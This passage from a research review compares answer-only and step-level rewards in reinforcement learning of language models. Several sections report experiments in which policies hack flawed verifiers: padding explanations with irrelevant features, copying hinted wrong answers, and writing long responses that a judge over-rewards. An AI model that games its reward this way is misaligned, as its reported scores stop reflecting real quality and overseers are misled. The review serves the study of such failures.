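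The reason is that an untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point. After a jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward no longer depends on what it did before. If it jumps at 10% of steps, it gets through a three-step question without jumping 73% of the time and a fifty-step question 0.5% of the time. On long questions the reward is therefore close to a coin flip, and a small improvement in the model's steps hardly changes it. An easy question tests only the last few steps, so its reward gives some of the information that a step score would. Easy questions also offer a way around the combination lock, since a learner can practise on locks with two or three switches.

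The theorem covers a one-layer transformer with simplified attention that starts out going forward slightly more often than backward and is trained with exact averages instead of samples. It also requires the training questions to be either very easy or quite hard, a condition Ran-Milo and colleagues regard as a by-product of the proof. They tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, using systems of arithmetic equations graded by how much reasoning they need. The table compares all the models on the same test, at level 15.

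| Training questions | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The last row is the most informative because that model never saw a question as hard as the test. Training loss had levelled off in the run on hard questions only, so stopping too early does not explain its low score. Variety does not fully explain the difference either, because easy questions still helped when Ran-Milo and colleagues held fixed the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest questions and the amount of training. Very easy questions alone did not work. On a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies, a language model annotator classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back and then computing forward, although training had not scored individual steps. A team whose answer-only training has stalled should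 therefore try adding easier questions before it pays for step labels.

### From the theorems to large models

We can't tell from these proofs whether a process reward will be worth the expense on a particular large model. An extra factor of $H$ is 5 if the steps are the five moves in the library problem, but 10,000 if they are ten thousand tokens, and the bounds leave out constants that could outweigh it in either case. The proofs also describe the best algorithms theorists could devise, which search whole families of functions in ways that nobody can carry out for a modern network. GRPO might do much worse than these algorithms on badly covered problems. It might also do much better on the questions people use in practice, because a pretrained model begins with most of the relevant skill.

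The comparisons of data needs also favor step feedback unrealistically, because they assume that a step reward is correct on average and takes no resources to obtain. None of the theorems here covers a policy that learns to exploit its scorer, as the one that Agrawal and colleagues trained on a PRM did. The proofs that step feedback needs fewer attempts therefore apply to an idealized scorer that doesn't exist in practice.

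These results mostly don't cover transfer to other questions either. The α and β theorem applies to the training questions, and Wen and colleagues state that it guarantees nothing about others. Training their model on math problems with whole-number answers did not improve its score on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a learned method extends to harder questions, but only within one task whose rules never change.

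## Experiments on artificial tasks where the true score is known

The theorems about step feedback assume a reward with known properties, but in ordinary training nobody knows the true quality of each rollout. In an artificial task, researchers write the rules, so a program can compute the right answer and often the right reasons. They can train the policy on a deliberately flawed reward and record the true score of the same rollouts at every step. Reward hacking appears as a growing gap between the two scores, and the researchers know what caused it because they chose the flaw.

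### An exact score for reasons

Arunkumar and colleagues based their task on access control, the software that allows or blocks requests to a computer system. Each request has ten features, such as the tool it would use, the user's role and whether the user has logged in. An ordered list of rules, which they call a gate, determines the decision for each of the 124,416 possible requests. The policy reads a request, the rules and the decision, then explains the decision in two to four sentences. A good explanation cites the features the decision depended on and no others.

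A program can check this exactly by holding the cited features fixed and testing whether any combination of the others changes the decision. If none does, the cited features are a *sufficient reason*. The reason is *minimal* if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. Suppose a gate blocks a request only when the user has not logged in and the message contains a password. When it blocks a request, those two features together are the only minimal sufficient reason. All ten features together are also sufficient but not minimal, because the other eight are irrelevant.

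Let $P$ be the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and let $R$ be the largest share of any one minimal reason that the citations cover. The exact score is

$$r^* = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

less penalties for running too long or stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites the two right features scores 1. One that cites all ten has $P = 0.2$ and $R = 1$, so it scores 0.33.

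### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven flawed versions of this score, each modelled on a shortcut that designers take. The answer-only check scores only whether the decision is right. A sufficiency check measures how far the cited features settle the decision, and a recall-only check uses $R$ without $P$, so neither penalises irrelevant citations. A noisy check has a fixed probability of error in recording whether each feature was cited. A coarse check does not distinguish between similar features, and an outdated one lacks one of the gate's rules. The seventh uses a language model to decide which features an explanation cites.

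Before training any policy, they audited each verifier to predict which flaws would matter. They generated explanations with known citations for 60 requests. Some were faithful, some cited every feature and some cited only irrelevant ones. *Selection error* is the probability, over pairs of explanations with different true scores, that the verifier scores the worse one higher, with a tie counting as half. For example, suppose the process scores of the four library rollouts are the true scores. The answer-only reward ties A with B and C with D, ranks the lucky B above the sounder C, and ranks the other three pairs correctly. Its selection error is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/6, or 0.33.

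The audit also records whether a verifier scores explanations above their true value on average (*optimistic*) or below it (*pessimistic*).

On a fixed gate, the answer-only check had a selection error of 0.504, so it ranked explanations no better than chance. The sufficiency check had an error of 0.208, because it gives the full score to an explanation that cites everything. A verifier's overall error rate can be a poor guide to its selection error. For example, one outdated check that had lost an important rule decided 10% of all requests wrongly, but its selection error was only 0.042.

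### Training against each verifier

The policy was a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each run took 150 steps and used a GRPO-style comparison within groups of eight rollouts. Before these runs, supervised training had brought the policy's true score to 0.731 on 96 requests from four gates that it never trained on. The table gives the true score on those requests after each run. The selection errors and gaps in the table come from a second audit, which used the training gates. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two runs.

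| Reward used in training | Selection error | Average gap from true score | Final true score | Steps with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Answer only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
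| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Coarse features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

Training on the exact score raised true quality to 0.871 on average, a gain of 0.14 on unfamiliar gates. But one run on the exact score collapsed to about 0.40 under an earlier recipe with larger learning steps, groups of four and no cap on update size.

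With the answer-only check, nearly every rollout stated the right decision and scored 1, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no signal. True quality fell slightly, to 0.714. This is a harsh test of answer-only rewards because the prompt already contains the decision, which leaves the check almost nothing to verify. A policy that solves a third of its mathematics problems would still learn from the same kind of reward. The result applies best when a policy already gets its answers right and its designer wants better reasons.

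The sufficiency check produced clear reward hacking. By the end, its score on the held-out requests was 0.940, while true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite extra features that did not matter. One late explanation cited eight features of which three mattered, which gives $P = 0.375$, $R = 1$ and a true score of 0.55, but it got full marks on the sufficiency check. In the last steps of the two runs, the policy cited 7.5 and 8.6 features on average, compared with about 3.9 under the exact score. Its explanations did not get longer, so monitoring only their length would have missed the change.

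The recall-only check led to the same padding, with a reported score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692. Chen, Shieh and Bing anticipated this hack in *LongRLVR* and chose not to reward recall alone. These runs support their decision.

Some verifiers with very inaccurate scores did not hurt training. In the late steps, the outdated check scored explanations 0.31 to 0.38 below their true value, yet the policy learned about as much from it as from the exact score. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so a verifier that lowers all their scores equally leaves the advantages unchanged. The language-model judge's scores were too high at the start of training, 0.884 against a true 0.731, so Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the policy to hack it. But the audit had found few ranking errors, and in the single run with this judge, the policy ended up doing as well as in the exact-score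 runs.

They summarise these results with a formula. The loss in true score, compared with exact-score training, is roughly

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error, $u$ is the share of steps that gave a signal, and $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, $1.81 \times 0.209 \times 0.547$ gives 0.21, and the measured loss was 0.20. The fit is less impressive than it looks, since they chose the constants after seeing these runs.

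The larger $\beta$ led them to advise designers to prefer pessimistic verifiers. The table only partly supports this advice, because the verifier with 15% noise, which is pessimistic, did as much total damage as the sufficiency check. But the optimistic checks did their damage in about half as many effective steps. They were also harder to detect, because their reported scores were close to perfect, while those of the verifier with 15% noise were only 0.52 and 0.35 at the end of its two runs.

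### Which findings held up in repeat runs

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training code for different software and hardware and ran eight more configurations with two models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini. They recorded their predictions before the runs. Of the predictions they could score on this task, nine held, six failed, and one held only within the noise.

In all ten repeat comparisons, training on the sufficiency check again ended with a lower true score than training on the exact score, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. The recall-only check again failed through padding, and did more damage than the sufficiency check in a matched run (0.122 against 0.083). The answer-only check gave no signal in 113 of 150 steps, and the outdated and coarse checks did little or no harm.

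The damage was smaller in the repeats. The original runs lost 0.218 to the sufficiency check on average, while the repeats lost between 0.017 and 0.096. Both values of $\beta$ fell by more than two thirds, although the one for optimistic verifiers remained larger. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether the number of trainable weights, the compression of the base model or the numerical precision of the trained weights explained the difference, and none did. The fall from 0.731 to 0.667 is therefore good evidence that a policy can hack such a check, but a poor estimate of how much quality a designer should expect to lose.

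Longer supervised training before reinforcement learning made the hack worse for Phi-3.5-mini. After a short supervised stage, the sufficiency check did no detectable damage. After a longer stage, which raised the score of the matching exact-reward run from 0.672 to 0.764, the damage was 0.087. Raising Qwen3-4B's competence in the same way made no clear difference, so Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that a policy below some threshold of competence is too weak to exploit the flaw.

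An answer-only reward also did more harm than its lack of signal might suggest. It lowered the true score by 0.019 in one matched run and by 0.094 with a different random seed, as much as the sufficiency check did. The few steps that produced updates changed the reasoning in ways that the reward did not measure.

They also tested the trained policies on five real sets of access rules. The hacked policy still padded its explanations, but it had the highest average score, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two policies trained on the exact score and 0.728 for the untrained model. The differences were within the margin of error, so the benefit of the exact reward did not measurably transfer. The comparison also shows that the "true" score can favour citing features indiscriminately when a rule set has few to cite.

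### Changing the weight of the process score

The access-control runs used different verifiers. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used the same two exact checks throughout and varied the balance between them. They trained a small, 107-million-parameter language model from scratch on computer-generated stories in which people give, lend, break and exchange objects and are related to one another. Because a program wrote each story, every correct step of the solution was also known.

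The questions call for four kinds of reasoning. In a deductive question, the model follows the events forward to work out, for example, who owns a chess piece at the end. An abductive question leaves out an event or a starting fact, which the model has to recover. If Charity owns a chess piece at one step and Esther owns it just before the next, the missing event may be an exchange between them. In an inductive question, the model has to give a family relationship that follows the pattern in several examples. In an analogy question, it is given a pair of people and has to find someone who is related to a third person in the same way.

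Let $A$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let $P$ be 1 only if every step of the written solution matches the correct one. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases}\lambda P + (1-\lambda)A & \text{if } A = 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } A = 0,\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the process score. With $\lambda = 0$ this is an answer-only reward. With $\lambda = 0.8$, a right answer reached by faulty steps earns 0.2, and with $\lambda = 1$ it earns nothing. A wrong answer always earns nothing, however good the steps before it.

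Zhu and colleagues tried six weights from 0 to 1 on two mixtures of training questions. On both, the answer-only reward left abductive performance lower than before reinforcement learning. A weight of 0.2 was enough to reverse the decline. Deductive performance improved most at 0.8. Performance on inductive and analogy questions improved overall but showed no steady trend above 0.2.

GRPO's score normalisation may explain why a small weight on the process score had such a large effect. When every answer in a group is right, the process score alone directs the update, at any weight above 0. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.2 therefore makes these groups useful for training, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 only changes the balance between the process and answer scores in groups that also contain wrong answers.

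The test favoured the process reward in one respect, because Zhu and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if both its answer and its steps matched the key. Answer-only training does not reward writing the steps in the expected form, and a policy that stopped doing so would score worse even if it still found the missing event. The decline therefore shows that answer-only training can damage the written reasoning, but it may overstate any loss in the ability to find the answer. Each setting also had only one training run.

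Even with a heavily weighted process reward, abductive reasoning got worse on some questions. In the main experiments, which all used $\lambda = 0.8$, one policy trained on every level of difficulty except the easiest block, which it had learned in pretraining. The share of abductive questions from that block that it could solve within 128 attempts fell by 18 percentage points. The other three kinds of reasoning usually improved outside the training range, by about 50% to 70% as much as inside it.

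### When reward rises and correctness falls

A verifier of final answers can also accept wrong ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training on such a verifier raises the reward while making the policy worse. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a response and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the policy is correct with probability $p(1-q)$. Writing a dot for the rate of change during training, correctness falls when

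$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p.$$

The left side is the correctness lost as wrong responses take a larger share of the accepted ones, and the right side is the correctness gained as more responses are accepted. Suppose a policy starts with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.3$, so it is correct 35% of the time. If $p$ rises to 0.6 and $q$ to 0.4, correctness rises to 36%. If $p$ still rises to 0.6 but $q$ rises to 0.45, correctness falls to 33%, although the reward rises by the same amount.

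Two effects influence $q$. First, wrong responses that are already common contribute more to each update, so each update reinforces them more. In the simplest case, where a single question has one right, one wrongly accepted and one rejected answer, the wrongly accepted answer becomes more likely relative to the right one whenever it is the more common of the two. Second, a network's responses share parameters, so an update that favours right answers over rejected ones may also favour wrongly accepted ones, sometimes more strongly. This second effect can help or hurt, depending on the network.

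In a simulation using a simple model with fixed features, the outcome depended on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the ordinary training record cannot reveal the problem. Their proof compares two tasks that have the same prompts and verifier but differ in whether all the accepted responses are correct. The policy receives the same rewards in both, so its updates and the training record are also the same. A monitor that reads only this record therefore cannot tell the tasks apart. Designers often know something about the task that rules out one of the possibilities, and the proof does not cover monitors that use such knowledge.

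To test the theory on a language model, researchers asked Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt also contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong before them, so the model could earn full reward by copying it. They first trained the model on a mix of 30% correct, 30% copied and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

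Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses for true correctness. Each update includes an extra push against the errors that the audit finds. The method removes any part of this push that would, to a first approximation, slow the growth in acceptance, so probability taken from wrong responses has to go to correct ones. The policy reached 97.2% correctness when every accepted response was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were. This suggests that an expensive check of the reasoning need not run on every rollout. But these audits were always right, whereas a human or model judge of reasoning would sometimes make mistakes.

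In a set of arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, the experimenters made the verifier accept any response with a certain feature, such as a particular word. The loss of accuracy tracked how often the policy produced the feature at the start, multiplied by how much reward the feature added. Rewarding the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Rewarding responses that opened with "Certainly" left accuracy at 64.3%, and the policy did not exploit a feature that earned the reward only half the time. Across 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can trigger reliably may halt or destroy it.

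### Wrong answers that many questions share

Whether an accepted error spreads also depends on how many questions the verifier accepts it for. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on the 64 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. There are only 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could compute the exact probability of every answer at every step. For each question the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one, so its error rate was the same in every run. In some runs every question had a different wrong answer, in others groups of questions shared one, and in the most extreme case all 64 questions shared the same one.

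GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, which explains why it matters whether questions share the same wrong answer. Suppose that answer is 97. On a question where the verifier accepts 97, it gets a positive advantage. On a question where the verifier rejects it, 97 scores below the right answers in its group and gets a negative advantage. The same parameters produce the answers to all 64 questions, so these updates combine. If the verifier accepts 97 on only a few questions, the rejections elsewhere tend to make it less likely even where it is rewarded, but if the verifier accepts it on most questions, the combined updates make it more likely.

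Before reinforcement learning, the model answered correctly 44% of the time, and about 13% of its rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer belonged to a single question, training cut the wrong share of rewarded answers to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97.4%. When all the questions shared one wrong answer, the wrong share of rewarded answers averaged 16% after training, and accuracy averaged 84.0%. The wrong share varied widely across these ten runs, and in the median run it ended slightly below where it started.

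Those figures come from exact average updates. The effect was much stronger with sampled GRPO in groups of eight. A wrong answer still became less common if it was accepted on only one question, but when the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 questions, the share of wrong answers rose by 66 percentage points. The shift from decline to growth occurred when about 17 questions shared the accepted wrong answer.

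To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the network, so that training on one question could not affect another. The number of questions sharing the same accepted error then made almost no difference, and accuracy stayed at 95.9% even when all 64 shared it.

The number of questions is only a proxy for what drives the effect, which depends more on where the policy itself tends to give the wrong answer. In the main experiment, supervised training had taught the model to give it mostly on the questions where it was accepted. Li and colleagues also tried a model that gave the same wrong answer about equally often on every question, and training then suppressed the answer even when it was accepted on half the questions. Step size also mattered. At the two largest settings for their main optimiser, hacking grew even when each wrong answer belonged to only one question.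 The threshold of 17 questions therefore applies to one set-up. More generally, hacking ended higher when more questions shared the error, at every step size for which training remained stable.

These experiments also qualify the usual advice about GRPO's drift penalty. At its theoretical optimum, the penalty keeps the mix of right and wrong answers among the accepted ones the same as in the reference model. Training then cannot make a widely shared error more common, but it cannot remove a rare one either. When each wrong answer was specific to one question, a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

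When a designer can fix only some of a verifier's mistakes, the choice of which to fix can matter. Li and colleagues built a verifier that wrongly accepted one answer shared by all questions and another answer specific to each question. They compared removing the shared error with removing all the question-specific ones. Each repair eliminated 64 wrong acceptances, but removing the shared error led to 98.7% accuracy, against 90.9% for the other repair. With learning steps three times as large, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The verifier's own reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so someone monitoring only that reward would not have noticed the difference.

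Their result may help explain the access-control experiments. Padding is a shared error because it earns full marks from a sufficiency check on every request. A coincidence like rollout B's old purchase plan works only for one library report. If the same mechanism applies, training across varied questions should discourage coincidences and encourage tricks that earn high scores on every question. This is only an inference, because a shared error in the multiplication task is the same two-digit string on every question, and Li and colleagues did not test a shared method of producing errors.

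### Small models and planted errors

The policies in these experiments ranged from about 100,000 to four billion parameters. Arunkumar and colleagues tried to train one with eight billion but ran out of memory. Results could be better or worse with larger models. They solve more problems by sound methods, which gives a reward more good reasoning to reinforce, but they may also exploit flaws in the reward that a weak model cannot, as the result for Phi-3.5-mini suggests. Zhu and colleagues repeated their training with models of up to 1.02 billion parameters. Abductive accuracy rose with size from 20.7% to 33.5% but stayed far below accuracy on the other three kinds of reasoning. Those runs used only one process weight, so they do not show whether a larger model still needs the process score.

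In several experiments the researchers also made the hack easy to find. Moya and colleagues wrote it into each prompt and demonstrated it in supervised training, and Li and colleagues included the wrong answers in 3% of their supervised training data. These experiments show what happens once a policy sometimes produces a rewarded error, but not how often a policy would discover one unaided. The padding in the access-control task is better evidence on that point, because the policy increased it without seeing examples that cited every feature.

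Reasoning can be scored exactly in these tasks only because they have few valid solutions and a program can list them all. A mathematical proof can take many routes, and a checker that accepts only one approved sequence of steps would reject most of them. Designers therefore usually use a learned PRM, which may have unintended weaknesses, such as sensitivity to wording. An exact process score improved explanations on unfamiliar gates, which is a reason to want a reliable scorer but doesn't show that a learned one would be reliable enough.

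## Training comparisons in mathematics

Researchers have most often compared rewards in mathematics, by training the same model separately with different rewards. These comparisons rely on human annotators or another model to judge whether a solution is sound, so their results depend on how accurate those judgments are.

### Early comparisons, 2022 to 2024

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, more than a year before GRPO. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the school word problems of GSM8K by expert iteration, in which the model writes many solutions, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model trains on those. They counted wrong answers, and annotators checked 200 solutions with right answers from each trained model for flawed steps.

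In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on answers alone got the right total, 12, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

The table shows the main results. "Worked solutions" means supervised training on human-written solutions, which Uesato and colleagues count as process feedback because the model learns to imitate every step. The "answer-trained scorer" is a second model trained to predict, after each step, whether the final answer will be right. The "step-trained scorer" was also trained on human labels for individual steps.

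| Training | Choice among 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | Answer-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewards from answer-trained scorer | Answer-trained scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Worked solutions, then rewards from answer-trained scorer | Answer-trained scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
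| Worked solutions, then rewards from step-trained scorer | Step-trained scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have nearly the same share of wrong answers, but with answer-only training, far more of the right answers came from flawed reasoning. More surprisingly, in the last three rows, a scorer trained only on answer labels reduced flawed reasoning about as much as one trained on step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that the answer-trained scorer's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspect the scorer learned to recognise sound steps because that is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally.

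This probably depends on the subject. In school arithmetic a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer, so β in the α and β theorem is close to zero, and answer labels are nearly equivalent to step labels. The figures for flawed reasoning are also noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to agree on a flaw, and 31.7% if one was enough, so the difference between 3.4% and 3.8% is not meaningful. The step-trained scorer also had only 1,560 annotated solutions to learn from.

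The best-known result of the period, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), concerns a PRM that picks the best of many finished solutions. It is often cited in favour of process rewards, for instance in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but picking a solution is a different task from training a policy to write one.

*DeepSeekMath* made the first comparison under GRPO, in 2024. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with a score for every step did better on two benchmarks than the same model trained with one score per solution. DeepSeek plotted the difference but didn't report the numbers. In both cases, a learned reward model supplied the scores, rather than an exact check against the answer key. The result is evidence that a learned reward model helps more when it scores each step than when it scores only the end. It doesn't show that learned step scores work better than an exact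 check.

DeepSeek also found that a reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. When it retrained the reward model on the policy's latest solutions, mixed with 10% of the older data, accuracy improved again, mostly in the first round.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 scored answers

A year later DeepSeek stopped using learned scorers for reasoning tasks. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward for R1-Zero is the sum of the answer check and a format reward, weighted equally. The format reward depends only on whether the model put its reasoning between the designated markers.

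R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese. For the later model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward that scores the reasoning, but only for its language. This reward is the share of words in the target language, so reasoning with 950 English words out of 1,000 gets a reward of 0.95 on an English question. DeepSeek found that the language reward slightly lowered performance but kept it because people preferred the more readable text.

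DeepSeek objected that PRMs and learned answer scorers could be exploited, require extra resources to retrain, and complicate training. It also suspected that requiring a model to follow human-defined ways of reasoning would keep it from finding better ones. DeepSeek still used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no program can check the answer, and encountered exploitation there. It limited these preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

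These reasons concern the weaknesses of the scorers DeepSeek had in 2025 and the resources they required. A scorer that is harder to exploit might still help, and R1-Zero's accuracy on competition problems is weak evidence of how often its right answers followed from its reasoning.

### Right answers without sound reasoning

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, with an answer-only reward. Four annotators then read its solutions to problems from four benchmarks and sorted the correct answers reached through flawed reasoning into six types.

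| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x \neq 0$; the solution happens to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declares a rule for all $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle step | After confused working, writes the correct $x = 1003$ with no justification | 21 |
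| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x\rvert$ | 15 |

These flaws are not equally serious. A teacher might take off one mark for failing to check that $x$ is not zero, but would give almost no marks to a solution with a miracle step. Any count of "unsound" solutions therefore depends on how strict the reader is, and the most common flaw here is one of the milder ones.

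Mang and colleagues were most interested in miracle steps, because the answer seemed to come from somewhere other than the working. To test this, they made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had taken a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of lucky answer. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers below 1,000, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time.

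They conclude that the model had probably memorised many of the answers from its pretraining data, though they concede that the link is only a correlation. In one of their examples, the answer is 809, but the model's candidates also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like good estimation than recall. Either way, the model can reach the answer without deriving it, and an answer-only reward reinforces this as strongly as a proof.

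Mang and colleagues' remedy is a marking scheme, or rubric, for each problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, with criteria aimed at the six types of flaw, and used them to mark sample solutions from 0 to 10. A four-billion-parameter model then learned to give the same marks, and its mark became the policy's entire reward. They measured how well this scorer spotted lucky answers with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms. The rubric scorer reached 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a general model given a list of the six types and 0.38 for an existing seven-billion-parameter PRM. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions that the rubric scorer gave full marks were lucky.

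They trained the same base model twice on 9,000 problems for 200 steps, once with each reward, using PPO instead of GRPO. They then gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at every problem of the 2024 AIME. The model trained with the answer-only reward produced at least one solution with both a correct answer and sound reasoning for 26.7% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for the model trained with the rubric reward. Counting only answers, the success rate was 31.2 points higher for the answer-only model, at about 58%, and 21.3 points higher for the rubric model, at about 84%. The rubric model was ahead on all four benchmarks at every number of attempts.

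Across the evaluation, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer solutions, which leave more room for harmless mistakes. Longer responses were slightly less likely to be judged sound, so the policy was not simply scoring better by writing more.

The size of the gain is uncertain because Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the solutions used to train the scorer, and judged which of the final solutions were sound. Human annotators mostly agreed with its verdicts (an F1 of 0.90) and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. But when a model makes 1,024 attempts at a problem and needs only one accepted solution, even a judge that rarely accepts unsound solutions may wrongly count the problem as solved. Mang and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate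 the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of learning from Gemini, which is far stronger than the policy. They could not afford to have Gemini score every step directly without a rubric, which would have taken about 200 calls per problem.

### When the process score is most of the reward

Results are less clear-cut for much smaller models. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and varied only the reward. Their process score uses a program instead of a learned model to compare the result of each calculation in the response with the results in the reference solution. The score is the share of steps that match, minus a penalty for responses with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

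| Weight on the process score | Accuracy on 1,319 test questions |
|---|---|
| 0 (answer only) | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 1 (process only) | 63.7% |

The ten-point gain from process-only training is large, but the process score partly depends on the answer. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer, so a policy rewarded for matching steps is also partly rewarded for getting the answer right. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two scores conflict when the process weight is 0.1, but each figure comes from a single run, so chance variation could also explain the four-point dip.

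On a sample of 45 questions, Palandye and colleagues report that 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically well formed, against 40% for the answer-only model and 56% for the model before training. These results contradict the abstract, which says that process-only training also improved the reasoning. The process-only model wrote on average six and a half more steps than the reference and often repeated or contradicted itself. It had learned to produce the right intermediate numbers, which the program checked, without always connecting them. The mixture with a weight of 0.9 did best, with 60% of its solutions well formed. This suggests that even a little weight on the answer helps keep a solution coherent, but the sample is small and the effect needs a larger test.

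A high process weight lowered accuracy in a larger model. *SCRIBE* (2026), which describes a training method for models that use tools, compares four weights on the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A weight of 0.3 gave 95.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 63.3% on the 2025 AIME. At 0.7 the scores fell to 82.7% and 33.4%. These results show that the ranking found by Palandye and colleagues is not a general rule. The comparison doesn't include an answer-only reward, since the lowest weight was 0.1.

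A process-only reward from a learned judge can make a policy's accuracy collapse. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 problems and used a 20-billion-parameter model to mark each solution 0, 0.5 or 1 for its reasoning. When that mark was the whole reward, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, first rose to 44.0%. But the judge gave higher marks to long, thorough-looking responses, and the policy learned to produce them. Accuracy fell to 2.4%, by which point the judge was giving full marks.

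*PRPO* (2026) suggests a different cause for such collapses: step scores fluctuate within a response, so the advantages point in conflicting directions and training becomes unstable. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different fixes. Smoother scores would help with the fluctuation but would not stop a judge from rewarding padding.

The same judge proved useful once the answer had priority. Tan and colleagues found that answer-only training peaked at 46.3% on OlympiadBench and then declined to 43.0%, as more groups contained only answers with the same score and so gave no signal. Multiplying the judge's mark by the answer score barely improved on that peak, reaching 46.7%. Accuracy reached 51.3% when they left the answer advantage unchanged and used the mark only to rank correct answers against one another. The judge and its marks were the same in all three cases, so how a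 score is used in the update can matter as much as where it comes from.

### Penalising only what follows the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), which uses its PRM only to locate the first mistake in responses with wrong answers. It uses the PRM this way because the first mistake has a definite position, and public benchmarks test how well PRMs find it. By contrast, a step score such as 0.6 is hard to interpret, because nobody can say what the true score should be.

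Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong responses and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. For 2025 AIME questions that the model had failed in all 32 attempts, they cut each attempt before its first mistake and had the model continue from there 32 times. Eight of the exam's 30 questions went from no right answers to at least one. Some of that improvement may come from the extra attempts, since a question could get 32 continuations for each failed attempt.

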